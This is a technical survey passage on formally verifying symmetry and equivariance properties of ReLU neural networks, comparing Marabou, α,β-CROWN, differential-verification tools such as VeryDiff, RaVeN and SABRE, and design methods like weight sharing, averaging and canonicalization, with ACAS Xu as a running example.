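In the version published at NASA Formal Methods 2022, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues link to their code and cut the results table for these trained networks to 15 queries. The shorter table omits the four-input network and one of Marabou's two proofs.

They also add a task closer to their aircraft example. A network receives the position, velocity and constant acceleration of two craft moving in two dimensions and predicts whether they will collide. Exchanging the two craft should not change the prediction, so this is an invariance property. They trained networks with 33 to 488 neurons on 100,000 examples and report 17 queries.

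The prototype found 11 counterexamples and was inconclusive six times, while Marabou found eight and timed out nine times. Neither proved any property. On the two largest networks, with 318 and 488 neurons, the prototype refuted all five properties in 2 to 10 seconds, while Marabou timed out on all five. On the 488-neuron network, Marabou had made only about six splits after 121 seconds.

Marabou refuted two properties on which the prototype was inconclusive, both with a tolerance of 0.7. In these cases, 0.5% and 1.1% of the test inputs violated the property. The prototype takes 10,000 samples at each layer of its backward search. Running that many random inputs directly through the network would almost certainly have revealed a violation. The backward search may have missed the violations because it was directed toward a spurious witness.

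Both tools failed to resolve four queries with a tolerance of 0.9. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that networks like these may satisfy the property. However, testing showed that the network with 138 neurons violates it, since only 99.9% of the test inputs passed.

### What a verifier added to testing

The preprint and the 2022 version together report 57 different queries on trained networks. In 50 of them, some test inputs failed, so the researchers had a counterexample before they ran either verifier. Even if 99.9% of inputs pass, a sample of about 4,600 random inputs has a 99% chance of including a violation, and networks this small can process that many in well under a second.

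In the other seven queries, all the test inputs passed, at least to the precision reported:

| Network | Tolerance | Prototype | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 3 inputs | 0.5 | inconclusive | counterexample |
| Largest of 3 inputs | 0.7 | inconclusive | proof |
| Largest of 3 inputs | 0.9 | inconclusive | proof |
| Largest of 4 inputs | 0.9 | counterexample | counterexample |
| Collision, 33 neurons | 0.9 | inconclusive | timeout |
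| Collision, 52 neurons | 0.9 | inconclusive | timeout |
| Collision, 90 neurons | 0.9 | inconclusive | timeout |

Marabou settled four of these, and the prototype settled one. The query with three inputs and a tolerance of 0.5 is the clearest case for using a verifier, since Marabou took 0.034 seconds to find a violation that testing had missed. The violation probably lies near a tie between the largest inputs.

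Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that their method scales much better than Marabou. The results support this for refuting false properties, but the papers don't include a comparison with random testing, which would have been more informative. The researchers attribute Marabou's better results on small networks to inefficiencies in their prototype. Faster code would shorten the running times but would not turn an inconclusive answer into a proof.

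### Newer verifiers

The 2021 version of Marabou used the Reluplex procedure, which repairs one violated neuron at a time. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, DeepSoI, which adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. The new version also recalculates bounds through the whole network at every new search state. Changes to the simplex solver cut its running time by more than half.

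*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) compares the two procedures on 990 queries about other networks. The older one solved 263 and the newer one 730. In three of the eleven groups of 90 queries, the older procedure solved none, while the newer one solved 42, 71 and 87.

α,β-CROWN is stronger still, at least on the standard benchmarks. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), it came first with 930.9 points, ahead of Marabou with 594.1. It also came first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, in which Marabou did not take part.

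A limited search found no rerun of the tie-class benchmark with Marabou 2.0, α,β-CROWN or any other newer verifier. The closest later works are a 2024 study and a 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues, which concern robustness and fairness rather than permuted inputs.

Newer verifiers would probably do better than the 2021 version of Marabou, but the larger hand-built networks may still be too hard for them. Marabou 2.0's default bounds relax each neuron separately, so matching neurons in the two copies do not cancel until the solver has split enough cases. Halving the time per split would make little difference with 61 billion pieces.

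Marabou 2.0 accepts several networks in one query, so the copies would not need to be merged. Its settings would also matter. When it divides a query among several processors, it splits the input ranges by default if there are ten inputs or fewer, but splitting at neurons is likely to work better, as in the swap example.

A rerun should also allow more time. The limit of about 100 seconds is close to the 116 seconds that VNN-COMP 2023 allowed for each ACAS Xu property, but each of those properties involves only one run of the network. In the 2026 experiments by Athavale and colleagues, one robustness proof on the ACAS benchmark took 6,914 seconds, just under the two-hour limit.

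## Bounding the difference between the two runs

A verifier that bounds each run separately reports large differences even where the two runs cancel. Tie classes keep the cancellation, but changing one weight by 0.05% is enough to lose it. Differential verification, a third approach, computes a range for the difference between the two runs at every neuron. Researchers developed it to check that two networks behave alike, for example before and after someone removes weights to make a network smaller, and checking a symmetry also requires comparing two runs.

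### Symmetry as equivalence

Define a second network by

g(x) = P_out⁻¹ f(P_in x).

It rearranges the input, runs f and undoes the rearrangement of the output. If f is exactly equivariant, g and f are the same function. In general,

f(P_in x) − P_out f(x) = P_out (g(x) − f(x)),

and P_out only reorders components and flips signs. The symmetry therefore holds with tolerance M exactly when g(x) and f(x) differ by at most M in every component, for every x in the box.

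g differs from f only in its first and last layers. The first weight matrix A becomes A·P_in, and the last layer's weights and bias are multiplied by P_out⁻¹. For the ACAS Xu mirror, this flips the signs of the two angle columns in the first matrix and, in the last layer, swaps weak left with weak right and strong left with strong right. If f ends with a ReLU, P_out⁻¹ can still be applied before the ReLU if it is a permutation, but not if it flips signs. A sign flip requires adding an affine layer after the ReLU in both networks, which is the identity in f and flips the signs in g.

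The same construction applies to the ACAS Xu networks used when the previous advisory was left or right. Here f is the left network and g is the right network with its input and output mirrored, so their hidden layers differ too.

Teuber and colleagues note that searching for a violation in this form is also NP-complete, but that a tool that receives f and g can exploit how similar their weights are.

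### Ranges for differences

Suppose a neuron of f has the input z, and the matching neuron of g has the input z + d. ReLU never decreases, and it never rises faster than its input. The outputs therefore differ by an amount

between min(0, d) and max(0, d).

This holds whether or not the neurons are active, so it helps with unstable neurons. If both are known to be active, the difference is exactly d, and if both are known to be inactive, it is 0.

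In an affine layer, let y be the values that f passes in and y + e the values that g passes in. The results differ by

W_g e + (W_g − W_f) y + (b_g − b_f),

where W and b are each network's weights and biases. The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the other two add whatever the layers themselves disagree on.

The swap example is f(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1)). Here P_in exchanges the columns of the weight matrix and P_out⁻¹ exchanges its rows, which restores the original matrix. So d = 0 for both neurons, and the bound on the difference is 0. The triangle relaxation gave a bound of 0.5 and reached 0 only after a split.

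The ramp network with the weight of 1000.5 is a harder test. Its neuron h1 has the input 1000.5x1 − 1000x2, and the partner of h1 is g's copy of h2, with the input 1000x1 − 1000x2. In the same way, the partner of h3 is g's copy of h4. With these pairs, and the reverse ones for h2 and h4, the first layer gives:

| Neuron of f | Partner's input minus its own | Range of the output difference |
|---|---|---|
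| h1 | −0.5x1 | −0.5 to 0 |
| h2 | 0.5x2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| h3 | −0.5x1 | −0.5 to 0 |
| h4 | 0.5x2 | 0 to 0.5 |

The second layer computes y1 = ReLU(h1 − h3). The difference in h1 − h3 between the two runs is at least −0.5 − 0 and at most 0 − (−0.5), so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The last ReLU cannot enlarge that range. The calculation for y2 = ReLU(h2 − h4) gives the same limits.

This calculation proves a tolerance of 0.5 without a split, and 0.5 is the smallest valid tolerance for this network. Tie classes gave a bound of about 4,001, and separate error terms gave about 1,000. The slope of 1000 does not loosen the bound here because the calculation never multiplies a difference by it. The mismatch of 0.5 arises in the first layer, and the second layer's weights are only 1 and −1.

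A mismatch in a later layer has a larger effect because it multiplies the neuron's value, not just a difference. Suppose the first-layer weights are all exactly 1000, but the second layer computes y1 = ReLU(1.001h1 − h3). The term (W_g − W_f) y is then −0.001h1, and h1 can reach 1,000, so the bound is 1. The true difference is also 1, since the network outputs (2, 0) on input (1, 0) but (0, 1) on input (0, 1).

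Plain ranges still get looser with depth. Suppose each neuron receives 50 inputs with weights of size 0.2, and each input may differ by up to 0.001 between the two runs. The neuron's own input may then differ by up to 0.01, and six such layers could raise the bound to 1,000. Much of this growth usually comes from the method of bounding, not from real differences between the runs. For example, the differences at h1 and h3 are both −0.5x1 when both pairs are active, so they cancel in h1 − h3, but this cancellation is lost when each difference is stored as a separate range. Practical tools therefore describe each difference as a function of the inputs, not just as a range.

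### Matching the neurons

All of this depends on comparing the right neurons. A tool that receives f and g would normally compare each neuron of f with the neuron of the same number in g. For the exactly symmetric ramp network, h1 has the input 1000x1 − 1000x2, and the first neuron of g has the input 1000x2 − 1000x1. These inputs can differ by 2,000, and plain ranges then give a bound of about 6,000 on the difference between the outputs, compared with 0 when the right neurons are paired.

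Comparing the two networks first requires an alignment, which matches each hidden neuron of f with the neuron of g that plays the same role. The neurons of g, along with their weights, are then reordered so that matched neurons are in the same position. This reordering does not change the function that g computes.

A mistaken alignment therefore only loosens the bounds and can't produce a false proof. This means guesswork and random samples are acceptable in the search for an alignment, though not in the verification itself.

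Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, which can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways, too many to try. But one can score each pair of neurons separately, for example by running f and g on a few thousand random inputs and recording the average difference between neuron i of f and neuron j of g. Matching each neuron of f to a different neuron of g with the lowest total score is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly for 50 neurons. The best-scoring alignment may not give the tightest bound, because the worst difference over the box matters more than the average.

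One could also compare the weights directly, starting in the first layer by looking for rows of A·P_in that are close to rows of A and have similar biases. These matches determine the column order of the next weight matrix, whose rows can then be compared in the same way.

Partners may also differ in scale. If one neuron has input z and its partner has input 2z but outgoing weights half as large, the two contribute the same amount to the next layer. The difference rule would still give a gap of z. Halving the partner's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights removes the gap without changing g.

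Some symmetric networks have no good alignment. Bollig's maximum network computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

and after a swap of the inputs it computes

ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1).

On the unit square, the last neuron in each run is always 0. Pairing the other neurons in the order given allows differences of up to 2 and 1, so the bound is 3. A better pairing matches ReLU(x1 − x2) with ReLU(x1), whose inputs differ by x2, and ReLU(x2) with ReLU(x2 − x1), whose inputs differ by −x1. The first difference then lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, which lowers the bound to 1. The true difference is 0, and the ordinary zonotope rule from DeepZ gives a bound of 0.5, so tracking differences is not always the better choice.

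Training can make a network's outputs nearly symmetric without making its weights nearly symmetric, because many different sets of weights compute similar functions. A left and a right ACAS Xu network come from separate training runs, so their hidden neurons are even less likely to correspond. If all the weights matched exactly, that would prove the symmetry, so difference bounds are most useful for networks that match closely but not exactly.

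### Tools that compare two networks

Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020 with two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. As Teuber and colleagues describe it, the method analyzes two networks of equal depth together, layer by layer. At each layer it computes lower and upper bounds on the difference between the networks, both linear in the input. The tools could prove that two networks' outputs stay within some ε of each other, but not that the networks always choose the same class.

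Teuber and colleagues' own tool, VeryDiff (2024), uses zonotopes instead. It propagates one zonotope through each network by the usual rule, and a third for the difference between them, which starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. The third zonotope shares its coefficients with the other two, so it can represent a difference that grows with a particular input. If one network has narrower layers than the other, VeryDiff pads them with rows of zeros.

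VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 10 in eight of nine comparisons, and of 4.5 in the ninth, when proving that two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other. When it compared networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider with versions that had some weights removed, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300.

Differential verification suits these benchmarks better than it suits symmetry properties. Removing weights from a network leaves the remaining neurons in place, so the original and the reduced network are already aligned. Teuber and colleagues limit their claim to networks with similar weight structures. We could expect comparable gains for g and f only after finding an alignment that makes their weights similar.

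They also found that difference bounds do not help verify that the two networks choose the same class on every input. They argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, however it represents the bounds. The 2M rule suggests why, since it applies only when the lead exceeds 2M, and the property also covers inputs where the lead is close to 0.

If the property covers only high-confidence decisions, the top class leads the others by a margin that the proof can use. VeryDiff proved 327% more benchmark queries than α,β-CROWN for this version of the property.

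### Tools that compare two inputs

Other tools run one network on two different inputs. The interleaved twin-network encoding of 2022 does this to check global robustness for inputs up to ε apart. It adds a variable for the difference between the two runs at each neuron, and linear constraints relate that variable to both runs.

RaVeN, which Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues published in 2024, uses the same limits. Fukuda and colleagues explain how it works. If d ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the difference between the outputs lies between two straight lines:

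l(u − d)/(u − l) and u(d − l)/(u − l).

For a range of −1 to 1, these bounds are (d − 1)/2 and (d + 1)/2. At d = 0 they allow an output difference of up to 0.5 in either direction, although the true difference is 0. RaVeN uses any further information about the neurons to tighten the bounds. For example, it sets the difference to 0 if both neurons are inactive, whatever the value of d.

Checking a symmetry in RaVeN by replacing the condition that the inputs are within ε with x' = P_in x can produce large differences between the runs, because RaVeN pairs every neuron with itself and x and P_in x can be far apart. In ACAS Xu, an intruder's bearing and its mirror image can differ by up to 2π, so the differences would be large from the first layer on. Reordering doesn't help, because there is only one network to reorder. Comparing the f and g of the equivalence form avoids this problem, but RaVeN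 assumes that both runs use the same weights, so Teuber and colleagues could not use it on their benchmarks. Tools such as VeryDiff therefore suit symmetry better than tools designed for two runs of a single network.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, present RACoon, a tool that adjusts the bounds of several runs together rather than computing differences at the neurons. Many verifiers use αz as a lower bound for ReLU(z), which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, and tune α to tighten the result. RACoon chooses the slopes in all runs to help verify the property that connects them.

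In the two-copy network for the swap example, the triangle relaxation gives h1' an upper bound of (z + 1)/2, where z is the input it shares with h2. Setting α = 0 gives the best lower bound on h2 alone, which is 0, but the resulting upper bound on h1' − h2 is 1. Setting α = 0.5 loosens the bound on h2 but lowers the bound on the difference to 0.5, because the two slopes cancel. A verifier that tunes its slopes on the two-copy network also reaches 0.5, because the difference is a single output of that network. RACoon's joint tuning would therefore add little to the ordinary two-copy approach for symmetry.

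Its main application is universal adversarial perturbations, where an attacker looks for one small change that causes errors on many images. Two images may each be vulnerable to some change, but not to the same one. Suppose the change is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and an image is classified correctly if its margin is at least 0. If the margins are at least 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, either bound can fall to −0.5. But the two bounds always average 0.5, so at least one image is classified correctly for every δ. Banerjee and Singh use gradient-based optimisation to find the best weights for such averages. They also bound how many digits of a binary string a network can misread when the same distortion affects every digit, and report substantially more precise results than earlier tools.

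RACoon does not split a problem into cases. RABBit, which Tarun Suresh, Banerjee and Singh published later in 2024, adds branch and bound for universal perturbations. According to Fukuda and colleagues, RABBit chooses and splits individual neurons, as single-run verifiers do.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE (2026), splits on the differences instead. It starts with RaVeN's bounds. If these are too loose, it picks a pair of neurons and treats the cases d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 separately. The output difference lies between 0 and d in the first case and between d and 0 in the second, which removes the unnecessary area between the two straight lines. On a tiny network in the paper, splitting an individual neuron gives bounds of −0.15 and 0.15 on the output difference, while splitting on the sign of a difference gives bounds of −0.067 and 0.15.

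To choose the pair, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It computes this estimate from the dual of the linear program used to find the bounds, a reformulation in which each neuron contributes a separate term. Computing how a split changes these terms takes a small, fixed amount of work, while solving the linear program again for every possible split would be too slow.

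Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. They ran RaVeN first and used the branching tools only on problems RaVeN left unresolved. The last column of the table gives the better of two versions that split individual neurons. One version uses a strategy similar to RABBit's, because RABBit itself handles a different property.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
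|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems (39%), with time limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem. The choice of split also mattered. SABRE solved 204 problems beyond those RaVeN solved, while branching on randomly chosen differences solved only 116.

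The neuron counts for the image networks make the method look more capable than it is for a symmetry on a wide region, because each of those problems covers only inputs close to one given image, with pixel values that vary by at most 12/256. The ACAS Xu problems are a better guide because they cover the networks' operating ranges, with inputs up to 0.1 apart. SABRE and RaVeN solved 109 of these 230 problems.

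When Fukuda and colleagues let more of the inputs vary, the average number of unstable neurons rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068, and SABRE's lead over the versions that split individual neurons grew. With an eighth of the inputs varying, SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems, and the other versions solved 39 and 40. With all inputs varying, SABRE solved 24, and the others solved 15 and 17. A symmetry check on a wide box also leaves many neurons unstable.

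But on the photographs, SABRE did worse when the two inputs had to be very close. At a distance of 1/256, it solved 5 problems, while the other two versions solved 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are small. In a well-aligned, nearly symmetric network, the differences would be small throughout, so splitting individual neurons might work better.

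SABRE is also incomplete. If d is positive, the output difference can still be anything from 0 to d, and more splits on signs cannot narrow this range. Splitting individual neurons could narrow it, and Fukuda and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of split for future work.

The table summarises what these tools compare.

| Tool | Networks | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff, NeuroDiff | two | identical | outputs within ε |
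| VeryDiff | two | identical | outputs within ε, same class, same class at high confidence |
| Interleaved twin-network encoding | one | at most ε apart | global robustness |
| RaVeN, as tested against SABRE | one | at most ε apart | global robustness |
| RACoon | one | different images with the same change | universal perturbations, misread digits |
| RABBit | one | different images with the same change | universal perturbations |
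| SABRE | one | at most ε apart | global robustness |

None of these properties rearranges the input, though a fairness check comes closer. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolbox that can prove, for whole regions of inputs, that a prediction stays the same when a sensitive attribute changes. The toolbox reports the proportion of inputs for which the proof succeeds, which would also be a useful measure for a symmetry that fails only near ties.

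### Refining a piecewise-linear representation

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks*, propose a method that does include equivariance among its properties. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces of its input region, and so is the difference

H(x) = f(P_in x) − P_out f(x).

Listing all the pieces in advance would take far too long, so the method creates them only when it needs them.

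The method uses branch and bound to check that the largest component of |H| never exceeds M. Each step splits one part of the region along a hyperplane, typically where a neuron switches, and the method always chooses the part with the widest gap between its lower and upper bounds. Once no relevant neuron can switch within a part, H is affine there, and linear programming finds its largest value exactly.

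In the swap example, both neurons switch on the same line, so the method stores that line once and settles the property with a single cut along it. In a trained network, matching neurons would usually need separate cuts, and the method has nothing equivalent to an alignment that would let it bound the difference without cutting.

The theorem on equivariance states that this procedure decides whether H is 0 everywhere, or at most ε, if the number of cuts is finite and the procedure eventually returns to every unfinished part. The number of cuts is finite for any ReLU network of fixed size, but it can be exponential. If the procedure reaches its limit on time or cuts, the answer is "unknown". The theorem is consistent with Bollig's result that an algorithm can decide such properties, and it describes a particular order of search. It covers convolutions and maximum operations as well as ReLU,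 but not attention layers, which multiply computed values together.

The equivariance experiments do not test this procedure. In one, Duan and colleagues shifted 100 small photographs by one pixel in each of eight directions and checked whether a convolutional network still predicted the same class. Such a shift is not quite a permutation, because it drops pixels at one edge and fills in new ones at the other. They report a pass rate of 85% and 58 failures, most of them for diagonal shifts. If all 800 comparisons counted, 58 failures would give a pass rate of about 93%.

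The other experiment used a network that processes a graph of 34 people in a karate club. Relabelling the people should relabel the outputs in the same way. Over 50 random relabellings, out of about 3 × 10^38 possible, the largest error was about 10⁻¹⁴. One would expect a rounding error of this size, since Duan and colleagues themselves show that such a network is equivariant by design.

Both experiments compare outputs at sampled inputs, so neither proves a symmetry over a region. The paper applies branch and bound to a region only to bound how much the graph network's output can change when one hidden channel is set to 0. The program computes these bounds from the affine piece at a single point in each part of the region. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are not certified until the part is fully refined, so a proof of symmetry would need the sound bounds from their theory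 instead.

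## Proving symmetry from the weights or building it in

When every neuron has an exact partner in the other run, one can prove a symmetry by comparing weights, without following any inputs through the network. Let h_0 = x, and let layer i compute

h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i),

so that the last layer, number L, gives f(x) = h_L. Suppose each hidden layer has a permutation matrix Q_i such that

W_1 P_in = Q_1 W_1, W_2 Q_1 = Q_2 W_2, …, W_L Q_(L−1) = P_out W_L,

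and these permutations leave the biases unchanged, so that Q_i b_i = b_i and P_out b_L = b_L. Then f(P_in x) = P_out f(x) for every input x, inside or outside any box.

The proof goes layer by layer. Write Q_0 for P_in and Q_L for P_out, and suppose that the transformed input gives layer i−1 the values Q_(i−1) h_(i−1). This is true for the input itself. Layer i then computes

ReLU(W_i Q_(i−1) h_(i−1) + b_i) = ReLU(Q_i W_i h_(i−1) + Q_i b_i) = Q_i h_i.

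The first step uses the conditions on the weights and biases, and the second works because ReLU applies the same function to each component. At the last layer this gives P_out f(x).

P_in may flip signs, and so may P_out if the last layer has no ReLU, but the hidden permutations may not. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a short proof that an invertible matrix commutes with ReLU only if it is a permutation combined with positive scaling. The condition therefore also works if the Q_i rescale neurons by positive factors.

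If normalisation adds an offset c to the transformed input, the first bias condition becomes W_1 c + b_1 = Q_1 b_1. To compare a left ACAS Xu network with its right counterpart, one puts the right network's weights on the left side of each equation and requires the right network's biases to equal Q_i b_i.

### The hand-built networks satisfy the condition

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that their hand-built networks are "quite symmetric" but do not prove the symmetry from the weights. The following derivation does.

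For every ordered pair of inputs i and j, the first layer has two neurons,

p_ij = ReLU(1000(x_i − x_j)) and q_ij = ReLU(1000(x_i − x_j) − 1).

The second layer combines them into the ramp r_ij = ReLU(p_ij − q_ij).

Let σ be any reordering that moves input i to place σ(i). Let Q_1 move p_ij to p_σ(i)σ(j) and q_ij to q_σ(i)σ(j), let Q_2 do the same for r_ij, and let P_out move output i to place σ(i). On the reordered input, neuron p_σ(i)σ(j) receives 1000(x_i − x_j), which is what p_ij received on the original input. The later layers match in the same way, since each r depends only on its own p and q, and each output adds the r's that share its first index. The biases also match, because all the p's have bias 0, all the q's have bias −1, and all the outputs share one bias.

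The networks are therefore exactly equivariant under all n! reorderings, not just the benchmark's rotation, and for inputs of any size. Proving this requires no search, whereas Marabou timed out on the rotation for four or more inputs.

### Finding the permutations

Checking a given set of permutations takes one pass over the weights. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights and 305 biases, so the check takes well under a second.

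If the weights match exactly, finding the permutations is also easy. One first merges neurons in a layer that have the same incoming weights and bias, adding their outgoing weights. Each row of W_1 P_in, together with its bias, can then match at most one row of W_1, so sorting the rows either finds Q_1 or shows that none exists. With Q_1 known, the same procedure finds Q_2, and so on.

Trained weights match only approximately, and the best match in one layer depends on the matches chosen in neighbouring layers. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which matches the neurons of separately trained networks, proves that finding the best match for all layers together is NP-hard. For more than two layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best, unless P = NP. If all layers but one are fixed, the task reduces to the assignment problem. A network and its mirrored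 version may be easier to match than two separately trained networks. However, Bökman and Kahl's matching method sometimes missed the true matches even in networks with built-in symmetry, mainly because many of the networks' filters were zero.

### Symmetry without matching weights

A network can be exactly symmetric and still fail the condition, as Bollig's maximum network does. Its hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), have no partners in the swapped run, even with positive scaling. But another network computes the same function and does satisfy the condition:

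½ [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)].

Here the swap exchanges the first two neurons and leaves the others alone.

Both networks rely on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which lets a value pass through a layer as if there were no ReLU. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, name this identity as one obstacle to a general converse. Their argument starts from the fact that an equivariant f is the same function as the mirrored network P_out⁻¹ f(P_in x). If a function determines its network's weights up to reordering and permitted rescaling of hidden neurons, the weights of f and the mirrored network can differ only by such changes, which is the condition above.

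Earlier work had proved that, for tanh and some other activation functions, the function determines the weights in this sense, excluding inactive and duplicate neurons. The question is still open for deep ReLU networks. Bökman and Kahl prove one small case, a two-layer network with no biases and square invertible weight matrices. In that case, the condition is both necessary and sufficient when positive scaling is allowed.

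### Sharing weights

A designer can make the condition true from the start by choosing the hidden permutations and sharing one parameter among weights that the condition requires to be equal. Training can then change the shared parameters without breaking the symmetry.

*Deep Sets* (2017) works out the weights for a layer that must respect every reordering of its n inputs. Reordering can move any diagonal entry of the weight matrix to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position. The matrix can therefore contain only two different numbers, one on the diagonal and one off it. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes it as λI + β11ᵀ, so each output is λ times its own input plus β times the sum of all the inputs. With ten inputs, two weights replace 100. The sum is computed only once, which is why *Deep Learning with Sets and Point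 Clouds* (2016) reports a running time proportional to n. Practical versions give each element several features, so λ and β become matrices.

For the ACAS Xu mirror symmetry, one could arrange the 50 neurons of each hidden layer in 25 pairs. If one neuron in the first layer has weights (a, b, c, d, e) for the distance, bearing, heading and two speeds, its partner has weights (a, −b, −c, d, e) and the same bias. Extending this pairing through all the layers leaves 6,500 of the 13,000 weights free. This applies to the nine networks used when the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict. For the others, one can train only the networks for previous left-turn advisories and define the right-turn networks as their mirror images, so 27 networks need training instead of 45.

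Consecutive layers must use the same transformation of the neurons between them, as *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017) points out. For example, a layer that outputs (ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2)) is equivariant because swapping x1 and x2 swaps its outputs. A second layer that returns its first input is invariant if the transformation leaves its inputs unchanged. Together they compute ReLU(x1), which is not invariant under the swap.

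Sharing can also reduce accuracy in a very small network. Bökman and Kahl consider approximating |x|, which is invariant under a sign flip, with a single hidden neuron and no biases. Requiring the network to have the same invariance forces it to output 0 everywhere, while the asymmetric ReLU(x) is correct for every positive x and has half the average error. With two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is symmetric and equals |x| exactly.

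### Averaging over the transformations

Averaging makes any existing network symmetric without retraining. If f should be odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output, one uses

½ (f(x) − f(−x)).

Replacing x by −x swaps the two terms, which changes the sign. For a whole group of transformations P_g with matching output transformations Q_g, the symmetric function is the average of Q_g⁻¹ f(P_g x) over the group. Transforming x by P_h only reorders the terms and applies Q_h to each of them. Computing the average takes two runs of the network per input for a mirror symmetry and 3,628,800 for all reorderings of ten inputs, or about an hour at a millisecond per run.

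If the correct function is symmetric, averaging cannot increase the largest error over a region closed under the symmetry, because each term is off by at most that much. But it can produce a decision that neither run would produce alone. Suppose the highest score wins, and a network gives "stay" 0.4, "left" 0.6 and "right" 0 for both an encounter and its mirror image. Mirroring the second result back swaps "left" and "right", which gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so "stay" wins even though a turn scored highest in both runs.

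A safety property of f therefore does not necessarily hold for the average. It holds if f also satisfies the mirrored property and the acceptable outputs form a convex set, as they do when a particular advisory must have the lowest score. Otherwise one has to verify the property on a network that contains two copies of f, so averaging moves the two-copy problem from the symmetry check to the other checks.

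### Mapping inputs to a standard form

One can also mirror the input only when necessary. For ACAS Xu, if the bearing θ is negative, a few lines of code mirror the encounter, run the network and mirror the scores back. The network then receives only encounters with intruders on the left, directly ahead or directly behind. For a set of numbers, the code could sort them, run the network and return the outputs to the original order. Either way, each input takes one run of the network, plus a comparison or a sort. Mirroring also makes other properties easier to verify, because only half the input region reaches the network.

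Extending a function by symmetry from half its domain can cause problems at the boundary. Suppose f should be odd but f(0) = 0.1. Using f(x) for x ≥ 0 and −f(−x) for x < 0 gives a function that jumps from about −0.1 to 0.1 at 0. It is also not odd at 0, where an odd function must equal 0. Averaging f(x) and −f(−x) avoids both problems.

For ACAS Xu, the scores can jump as an intruder crosses from just right of straight ahead to just left. The jump is the difference between f(P_in x) and P_out f(x) at θ = 0, so an ordinary two-run check on that slice, which has four free inputs instead of five, can bound it. The slice directly behind, at θ = π, needs the same check. At θ = 0, an encounter and its mirror image both have a bearing of 0, so the code also needs a rule based on the heading. If the heading is 0 too, the encounter is its own mirror image, and averaging the two results restores the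 symmetry.

Moving the boundary does not remove the jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves a general theorem that covers negating a vector with two or more components, and the mirror negates two angles. The two-angle case has a short proof. The standard form of a pair of angles v must be either v or −v, and v and −v must have the same standard form. Along a half-circle around the origin from v to −v, a standard form that never jumps cannot switch between keeping and negating its input. It would therefore give opposite results for v and −v, which contradicts the requirement that they match.

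Sorting is different because the sorted list changes continuously with the inputs, so it causes no jump when the output should be invariant. When the output should be equivariant, though, returning the outputs to their original order can cause a jump where two inputs are equal. For more complicated inputs, such as graphs, *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) states that a standard form can be hard to compute and is not unique for some inputs.

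### Mistakes in symmetric designs

A network designed to be symmetric can lose that symmetry when it is implemented. Many image networks shrink an image by processing every second column, starting from the left. With four columns, this selects columns 1 and 3, but on the mirrored image it selects what were columns 4 and 2. With five columns, it selects 1, 3 and 5 both times. Bökman and Kahl found that the usual image width of 224 pixels causes this mismatch at every stage of the common ResNet50 network. In networks trained to ignore mirroring, changing the width to 225 reduced the average relative difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image from 0.07 to 0.002.

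The theory can also be wrong. Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026), in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks*, build networks with partial symmetries, which move one part of a rectangular grid onto another. Each layer mixes in values from nearby points, so the symmetry holds only far enough from the edge of the moved part. Their formula gave a margin of 4 grid points for four layers. With that margin, a trained network with nonlinear activations had a relative error of 0.11 on a quarter-turn that should have been exact. The error fell to about 10⁻¹⁵ with a margin of 6, and they corrected the theory to say that the smaller margin is enough only for linear networks.

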